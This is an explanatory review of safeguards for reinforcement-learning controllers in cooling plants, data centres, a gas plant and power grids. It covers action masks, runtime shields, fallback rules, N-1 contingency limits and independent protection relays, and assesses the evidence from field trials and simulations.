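The agent saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, matches the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which the paper introduces the sites. Engineers had tuned the old rules while preparing the sites, so the gain over an untuned plant might be larger. The agent saved more in cool weather and at low load, probably because it has few choices when a plant is near full capacity.

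This is good evidence that the whole system beat competent rules in the conditions tested. The tests took place between seasons, so they are weaker evidence about midsummer, when the limits matter most. Savings grew during the experiment, but it is unclear how much of the growth came from better learning rather than software fixes and cooler autumn weather. The team did not compare individual components, because each version would have needed its own long run. The results therefore don't show how much the masks and margins reduced the energy savings, or how the agent would have behaved without them.

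The paper also gives no count of takeovers. If the agent often handed back control in difficult hours, its record would exclude those hours and look better as a result. Rawat describes the evidence as two live field experiments, without a broad and lasting rollout, which seems fair.

### Google's data centres in 2018

The method grew out of the system that Google had already put in charge of cooling in several of its data centres. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for that system, most of which have a counterpart at the Trane sites:

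| Google's mechanism | Counterpart at the Trane sites |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for violations | Automatic check for violations beyond a tolerance |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Automatic return to the old rules |
| Smooth transfer during failover | None described, though the agent could change each setpoint only by a limited step |
| Two-layer verification | Limits in the agent's search, then the building system's checks |
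| Constant communication between cloud and plant | None described |
| Uncertainty estimation | Disagreement among ten networks |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | The old sequence of operations |
| Human override at any time | Manual switch-off by either team |

The commercial buildings were in some ways harder to control than a Google data centre. Their cooling demand varied more, and the agent also chose how many pumps to run, which meant more combinations of actions and more limits.

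Gamble and Gao report that the gain in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They compared energy per unit of cooling with the sites' historical performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the difference. The Trane sites used a stronger design based on alternating days, so the larger Google figure is not evidence of a better agent.

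Rawat does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be predictive control, which uses a model to plan a few steps ahead. But Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind and Google, say their core reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. That is fairly strong evidence that the Google system uses reinforcement learning, although an agent that predicts 15 minutes ahead and searches for the best action is close to predictive control.

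The better-known 40% cut in cooling energy comes from an earlier Google system, described by DeepMind (2016), that only made recommendations, which people carried out. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics questioned whether others could reproduce the result. It contrasts this with a well-documented 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google from model predictive control, so large savings alone don't show that a plant needs reinforcement learning.

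### Deployments since then

The best-documented later result comes from a large production data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan et al. (2025) trained an agent on existing logs and gave it direct control of air-cooling units. During 2,000 hours (about 83 days) of experiments, it saved 14–21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operating limits. The result is encouraging, but the experiments were too short to reveal rare failures.

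The importance of such a saving depends on how much of a site's energy goes to cooling. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* puts cooling at 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy use. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey put it at around 10%. A 20% saving on cooling would therefore cut a site's total energy use by 2% to 8%.

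*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how Meta engineers kept the temperature and humidity limits fixed and applied reinforcement learning to the airflow setpoint. As at the Trane sites, the agent could not change the limits.

Newer data centres cool their AI chips with liquid, and the load can jump from idle to full within seconds. A conventional controller reacts only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra (2026), a company run by Jim Gao, who worked on the 2018 Google system, has an agent that monitors the computers' power draw and changes the coolant setpoint before the heat arrives. In tests on live clusters, including some belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave, the agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with a well-tuned conventional controller.

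Smaller overshoots let operators run the coolant warmer. If the temperature used to overshoot by 4 degrees and now overshoots by 1, an operator can raise the setpoint by 3 degrees with the same peak, which saves chiller energy. But the safety margin then depends on the agent. If a conventional controller takes over during a sudden load, the 4-degree overshoot returns on top of the warmer setpoint, so the setpoint should drop before or during a takeover. Phaidra's announcement does not describe the agent's limits or its fallback.

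Phaidra says it is extending the agents across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. CoreWeave confirms in a video that it uses "proactive AI agents" for liquid cooling but gives no measurements. GeekWire reported that CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Applied Digital had worked with Phaidra to test and deploy the method.

A smaller operator, TenHats, has signed a contract to keep an agent in continuous control of its cooling, according to FLUIX (2026), the company that supplies the agent. The agent works within limits that the operators approve. TenHats' data centre manager, Wade Orloski, said the project reduces energy costs by curbing peak demand. The contract shows that TenHats is satisfied, which is useful evidence but not a controlled comparison. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to other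 operators in estimating their own.

The automation company Yokogawa installed several coordinated reinforcement learning agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). They control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a chemical called an amine. Yokogawa trained the agents and checked their reliability in a simulator, then introduced them at the plant in three phases. It connected them through the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions in place.

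In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%. A detailed evaluation is still under way. Aramco's senior vice president for engineering services, Khalid Al Qahtani, called the project an important milestone but gave no figures. Yokogawa also reports that operators now intervene by hand much less often, which saves work but makes practice drills more important.

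## Limits on learned controllers in power grids

A cooling agent's commands act mainly on its own plant, but a command on a power grid can overload equipment far away. Electricity flows along every available path at once, so opening one line shifts its flow onto others. A safeguard for a grid agent therefore has to calculate how each command affects the whole network.

### What a grid agent can change

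| Action | Example | Limits on the command | Limits on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Open a line, or regroup the lines that meet at a substation | Nobody can open a line that is already open | Line loading, no area cut off |
| Generator output | Raise a gas plant by 20 MW | Minimum and maximum output, rate of change | Line loading, frequency |
| Storage | Charge a battery at 5 MW | Maximum charging and discharging power | Stored energy |
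| Voltage settings | Adjust a transformer | Range of settings | Voltage throughout the network |
| Restoring load | Reconnect a district after a blackout | One breaker at a time, for example | Total supply, voltage, line loading |

Checking whether a command would keep the grid within its limits requires a *power-flow calculation*, which works out the voltages and flows the command would produce. The main figure for a line is its loading, which is the flow divided by the line's rating. A line loaded slightly above 100% heats up and sags rather than failing at once, but its protection may eventually disconnect it.

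### The N-1 rule

The N-1 rule requires a grid with N components in service to stay within its limits after the unplanned loss of any one of them. Grid operators call such a loss a contingency.

Suppose two equal parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, connect a wind farm to a city. They carry 150 MW, 75 MW each, so both are well within their ratings. If one fails, the other has to carry all 150 MW, half as much again as its rating. The rule therefore permits a total of only 100 MW. If an agent chooses the transfer from a list of four levels, the mask looks like this:

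| Transfer | Each line now | Remaining line after a failure | Within limits now | Permitted under N-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 40 MW | 80 MW | Yes | Yes |
| 100 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW | Yes | Yes |
| 150 MW | 75 MW | 150 MW | Yes | No |
| 200 MW | 100 MW | 200 MW | Yes | No |

The rule leaves half of the lines' combined capacity unused. With $n$ equal lines rated at $R$, the limit is $(n-1)R$, so four such lines would leave a quarter unused. If the city needs 150 MW and replacement power costs €30 more per megawatt-hour, replacing the 50 MW above the limit costs an extra €1,500 an hour.

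Operators can use some of this capacity because lines take time to heat up. If each line can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, a transfer of 120 MW is acceptable as long as something reliably cuts it to 100 MW within 15 minutes of a failure. If the agent is supposed to make that cut, the safety of the extra 20 MW depends on the agent, so it is better to rely on a separate automatic scheme that engineers can test on its own.

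The rule also multiplies the calculations needed to check actions. On a grid with 59 lines, an agent that may open one line or do nothing has 60 actions. Testing each action with no other line lost takes 60 power-flow calculations. Testing each action against the loss of every remaining line in turn takes another 3,481.

### Masks for restoring power

After a storm cuts a district off from the main grid, local solar plants may be able to supply only some of its customers. In *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Load Restoration*, Vu, Vu and colleagues (2023) trained several agents to decide which customers to reconnect. Each agent controls the circuit breakers in one area and opens or closes one of them per step. The reward is the share of load restored, with more weight for critical customers.

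The agents use Q-learning, and a simulator tests their combined choice against limits on supply, voltage and line flow. If the combination fails, the software picks one agent at random, sets the value of its preferred action to minus infinity, and has the agents choose again. This repeats until a combination passes.

The smallest test network had nine loads totalling 3,461 kW and a supply of 2,600 kW. The agents reconnected loads of 400, 1,150, 843 and 170 kW, 2,563 kW in all. The smallest load still waiting was 128 kW, so the mask would have blocked every further reconnection. The table shows the power restored as a share of the available supply:

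| Test network | One agent, no mask | One agent, mask | Several agents, no mask | Several agents, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 nodes | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 123 nodes | 91.9% | 96.0% | Failed to converge | 96.0% |
| 8,500 nodes | Failed to converge | 64.7% | Failed to converge | 87.0% |

The mask did not change the final result on the smallest network, but it was essential on the largest, which had 77 breakers. *Safe Exploration Reinforcement Learning for Load Restoration using Invalid Action Masking* (2023), a shorter paper on the method listed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), reports zero violations in simulations of the two smaller networks.

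The case for safety after training is weaker. Vu and colleagues conclude that the mask guaranteed the limits in both training and testing, but the trained agents they describe act on local information without the mask. If the grid had 100 kW to spare, two such agents could each reconnect an 80 kW load and together exceed it. A central check would prevent this, but it needs the communication links that the design was meant to avoid. The agents also observe only which breakers are closed, so they would not detect a drop in solar supply, even if a cloud halved it.

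### Mapping commands into a safe set

A grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) trained an agent to correct such imbalances with fast-acting equipment such as batteries and wind turbines. The agent chooses an action every 0.05 seconds, so they wanted a safeguard that does not have to solve an optimisation problem each time.

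They begin with a simple linear controller and a control-invariant set in which it can keep the grid despite any disturbance up to a stated size. In each state, the permitted set contains every command that is certain to keep the grid inside that larger set. The linear controller's own command always qualifies, so it can serve as a centre:

$$u = Kx + \frac{\lVert v\rVert_\infty}{\gamma(v)}\,v$$

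Here $x$ is the state, $Kx$ is the linear controller's command, and $v$ is the network's output, with one number between −1 and 1 for each device. $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among those numbers. $\gamma(v)$ is the factor by which the permitted set must be scaled, with $Kx$ as the origin, for its edge to pass through $v$. The result works like the ray mask for robots.

Suppose a battery's permitted range is −20 to 60 MW and the linear controller would send 10 MW. If the agent outputs 0, the battery gets that command. An output of 0.5 moves the command halfway to the upper limit, to 35 MW, and −0.5 moves it halfway to the lower limit, to −5 MW. Every output is safe, and the agent can reach every permitted command except when the grid is at the edge of the invariant set, where the theorem doesn't apply.

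Tabas and Zhang simulated a small grid with three generators, three controllable power sources and three loads. They limited the deviation of each generator's rotor angle to 0.1 radians. With the mapping, the agent stayed within this limit from the start of training. An agent trained with a penalty broke the limit at first, learned to stay within it, then broke it again in testing. The agent with the mapping also ran at lower cost than the linear controller in several test runs.

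The guarantee assumes a fixed network. Losing a line changes the equations behind the safe set, and Tabas and Zhang leave such changes to later work. Their mapping therefore handles fluctuating demand but does not by itself satisfy the N-1 rule.

### Holding energy in reserve

Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, build a contingency, the loss of the outside grid, into the safe set. In their simulation, a house with a solar panel and two batteries must always be able to run on its own for an hour. Each minute, the agent decides how much power to buy, sell, store or take from the batteries.

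The software works backwards from the end of the hour. Let $X_{60}$ contain every state in which both batteries are within their charge limits, $X_{\text{lim}}$. Then, for each earlier minute,

$$X_k = \{\,x \in X_{\text{lim}} : \text{some allowed battery command leads from } x \text{ into } X_{k+1}\,\}$$

The calculation uses a pessimistic forecast of demand and sunshine. After 60 backward steps, $X_0$ contains the charge levels from which the house can get through the hour.

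If the house will need 3 kW more than the panel supplies for an hour, the batteries must deliver 3 kWh. They lose 2% when discharging and must each keep 0.34 kWh, so together they need to hold about 3.7 kWh. The batteries can hold enough energy in total and still be unable to cover the shortfall. For example, one full battery holds enough energy to cover a 5 kW shortfall for an hour, but it can deliver only 3.5 kW, so the other must hold some charge too.

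A projection filter keeps the batteries in the safe set. During training, the agent also pays a penalty proportional to the correction. Eichelbeck and colleagues tested this agent for 50 simulated days with and without the part of the filter that protects the reserve. They compared it with a baseline agent trained with a penalty for using up the reserve but no filter to protect it:

| Controller | Largest shortfall in the reserve | Average daily cost |
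|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with the filter, filter on | 0 kWh, apart from rounding | 122.7 |
| Same agent, reserve protection off | 0.40 kWh | 121.4 |
| Baseline agent | 0.67 kWh | 114.3 |

The protected agent's costs were about 7% higher than the baseline's, which is a fair estimate of what the reserve costs in this house. Most of the difference remained when the filter was off, because the agent had learned to keep more energy in the batteries. It still let the reserve run short without the filter, so it depended on the filter for safety. The filter took at most 0.23 seconds per decision. The guarantee covers a one-hour outage, and only if the forecast errors stay within their assumed bounds.

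### Fallback rules in energy management

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a heat and power plant of the kind a factory or campus may have, with a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, wind, solar and storage. A safeguard checks whether each command the agent proposes would keep heat production within 15% of demand. If a command fails, the SafeFallback method applies a fixed rule instead, which runs the combined unit first and uses the boiler for the rest. With this method, the agent stores both the proposed command, with a penalty, and the executed one. The GiveSafe method penalises the agent and has it propose again until a command passes.

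In the table, 100% is the score of an agent trained without a safeguard. Each result is an average of five runs, each with 15 simulated years of training:

| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
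| Projection | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The fixed rule made even an untrained agent useful, which matters if the agent has to learn on a working plant. Projection scored slightly higher by the end of training but lower at the start, because the permitted command nearest to a proposal far outside the limits can still be a poor one. Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, combined the two, using projection for small errors and the fixed rule for large ones. In their simulations, this raised the starting score from 86.1% with projection alone to 92.4%.

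The fallback rule needs checking too, because SafeFallback executes its commands without testing them. When heat demand is 1.1 MW, the rule runs the combined unit at its maximum of 1.0 MW and sets the boiler to 0.1 MW. The boiler's minimum is 0.2 MW, so the plant will make slightly too much heat or slightly too little. This mismatch is harmless here, but a worse rule could break the limit.

### A trial in four test houses

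Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, put the combined safeguard on physical equipment. They used four replicas of household electrical systems in Belgium, with real batteries and solar panels. Electric heaters stood in for appliances and a car charger. Four controllers each ran every house for 12 days, and the same safeguard checked all of them every five seconds:

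| Controller | Electricity cost | Energy drawn above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | €171.7 | 408 Wh |
| Decision tree | €171.7 | 27 Wh |
| Model predictive control | €172.8 | 296 Wh |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | 594 Wh |

The agent cost about 25% more than the others, but it was still learning and had made only 1,152 decisions per house. In an earlier simulation, such an agent took about two years to match predictive control. Ruddick and colleagues estimate that learning for that long would cost about €334 per house.

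The safety result is more worrying, because all four controllers exceeded the limit despite the safeguard. The safeguard's model of the batteries was wrong at low charge. One battery could keep discharging below 10%, but once it stopped, it had to recharge before it could discharge again. Ruddick and colleagues found no mention of this behaviour in the manufacturer's documents. The safeguard's solver also failed in about 0.03% of its runs, or roughly five times a day in each house.

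In one house, the main breaker tripped although the software had detected no violation. The safeguard limited only *active power*, the part that does useful work, but the breaker carries the total current, which also depends on *reactive power*, the part that flows back and forth. With 9.2 kW of active and 3 kvar of reactive power, the total is $\sqrt{9.2^2 + 3^2}$, or about 9.7 kVA, above the house's limit of 9.2 kVA. Ruddick and colleagues corrected the formula halfway through the trial.

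### Agents that switch lines

Switching can relieve an overloaded line without changing any generator's output, but a large grid has a huge number of possible layouts. Agents in simulators such as Grid2Op, a widely used test bed, therefore usually work as follows:

1. While every line is below a threshold, such as 95% of its rating, the agent does nothing.
2. When a line passes the threshold, the policy ranks the possible actions.
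3. The software simulates the best few, along with doing nothing.
4. The agent executes the one with the lowest peak loading, or does nothing if no action improves on it.

Suppose the busiest line is at 97% of its limit and would reach 103% if the agent did nothing. One switching action would reduce the highest loading on any line to 91%. Another would relieve the busiest line further but push a different line to 104%. The agent takes the first action.

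This arrangement reduces wear on the breakers and confines the agent's mistakes to the few hours when the grid is under stress. But the agent may wait until the best options are no longer available. A threshold on present loading also does not account for the N-1 rule. In the wind-farm example, both lines are at only 75% when the transfer is already 50 MW too high under that rule.

Software has to distinguish a deliberate choice to do nothing from a failed action. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) describes an agent that opens lines to stop failures from spreading. If it tried to open a line that was already out, the simulator would do nothing, and the agent would misjudge the value of doing nothing. A mask therefore removes those lines from the agent's choices. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026)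 describes a softer approach, in which the agent learns from a separate cost signal for unsafe operation.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

Doing nothing is a sensible default on a healthy grid, but not on one whose condition is already worsening. An overloaded line keeps heating until its protection disconnects it, and the flow then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload too. Rising morning demand can overload a line even if no equipment fails. After a generator fails, the frequency keeps falling until something makes up the lost power.

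A grid can also be within its limits and still need action. If the wind farm's two lines together carry 100 MW and one fails, the other is exactly at its rating. But losing that line too would cut the connection, so operators need to restore a second path or reduce the city's reliance on the remaining one.

A safeguard that replaces rejected actions with doing nothing should also simulate doing nothing. If both options would break the limit, it should choose the less harmful one or call a contingency controller that can reduce generation or disconnect some customers.

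### A runtime shield on an unseen grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a safety filter of this kind, called a shield, in Grid2Op. The agent can open a single line or do nothing. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its rating. The main text also describes a search for the nearest safe alternative, but the implementation details give only the replacement with doing nothing, and no check that doing nothing is safe.

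That can make matters worse, because the shield rejects an action that would hold a line at 99% even when doing nothing would take it to 104%.

Malik trained the agents on a small grid, then tested them there with a line forced out of service and on a larger grid they had never seen. The two-level agent chooses a goal for the grid's layout, and a lower layer carries it out. Runs lasted at most 200 steps:

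| Controller | Small grid, steps survived | Small grid, peak loading | Unseen grid, steps survived | Unseen grid, peak loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level agent | 50 | 121% | 200 | 88% |
| Single-level agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 200 | 91% |
| Two-level agent | Not reported | Not reported | 200 | 98% |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 200 | 87% |

On the damaged small grid, the shield more than tripled the single-level agent's survival time, but average peak loading was still 114%, so the shield did not enforce its 98% limit. This contradicts Malik's description of safety as a runtime invariant, meaning a property that holds at every step. Adding the two-level design lowered average peak loading to 85% and reduced vetoes from 23.6 to 0.25 per run.

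The unseen grid was a weak test of survival, because every controller lasted all 200 steps, including the single-level agent with no shield. The shield lowered the two-level agent's peak loading from 98% to 87%, but it vetoed 12.4 actions per run. Malik does not explain how a network with one output per line on the small grid could control a grid with a different number of lines. The shield checks only the grid's current state, not what would happen after another failure, so an action can pass the shield and still violate the N-1 rule.

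### From simulation to real grids

The results for restoring load, controlling frequency and switching lines all come from simulation, and Malik says learned controllers have seen limited use on real power systems. The evidence from working equipment comes mostly from the customer's side of the meter, where a mistake usually affects one building. Ruddick and colleagues ran their own trial and also cite a four-week experiment in which an agent coordinated the electricity demand of eight residential buildings. A simpler controller shared out the power and could override any action that threatened the residents' comfort.

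An agent can also advise operators without controlling the grid itself. It proposes a switching action, software tests the action against the N-1 rule, and an operator decides whether to carry it out. The share of proposals that operators reject serves as an intervention rate. A low rate is encouraging only if operators have time to examine the proposals and sometimes find faults in them. It is also weak evidence about emergencies, when an operator may have only seconds to decide.

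### Why protection relays stay independent

A *protection relay* measures the current or voltage at a piece of equipment and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. After a short circuit, it usually has to act within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for an agent that decides every few minutes. It also has to work when the control room's computers or communications fail.

A relay that operates independently of the software protects against mistakes that the agent and its safety filter share. A filter with a wrong model can allow a dangerous command, but a relay responds to what it measures at the equipment. In the Belgian test house, the software had allowed the power level, but the breaker tripped because the current was too high. The agent should therefore be unable to change a relay's settings or delay its action.

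Relays can't replace the N-1 mask, however, because they protect equipment by disconnecting it, which may leave customers without power and push more flow onto other lines. Training simulators need to include these disconnections, or the agent will learn to rely on lines that the relays would have disconnected.

Some researchers are applying reinforcement learning to protection itself. In *Physics-informed Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Generator Out-of-step Protection for Power Systems* (2023), Hossain, Mahapatra and colleagues trained an agent to protect generators that fall out of step with the rest of the grid, and tested it on a standard 300-bus model. The agent learns an action mask together with its policy. A mask and a policy that learn from the same simulations can share the same errors, so a generator with such an agent would still need a conventional relay that works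 independently of the agent.
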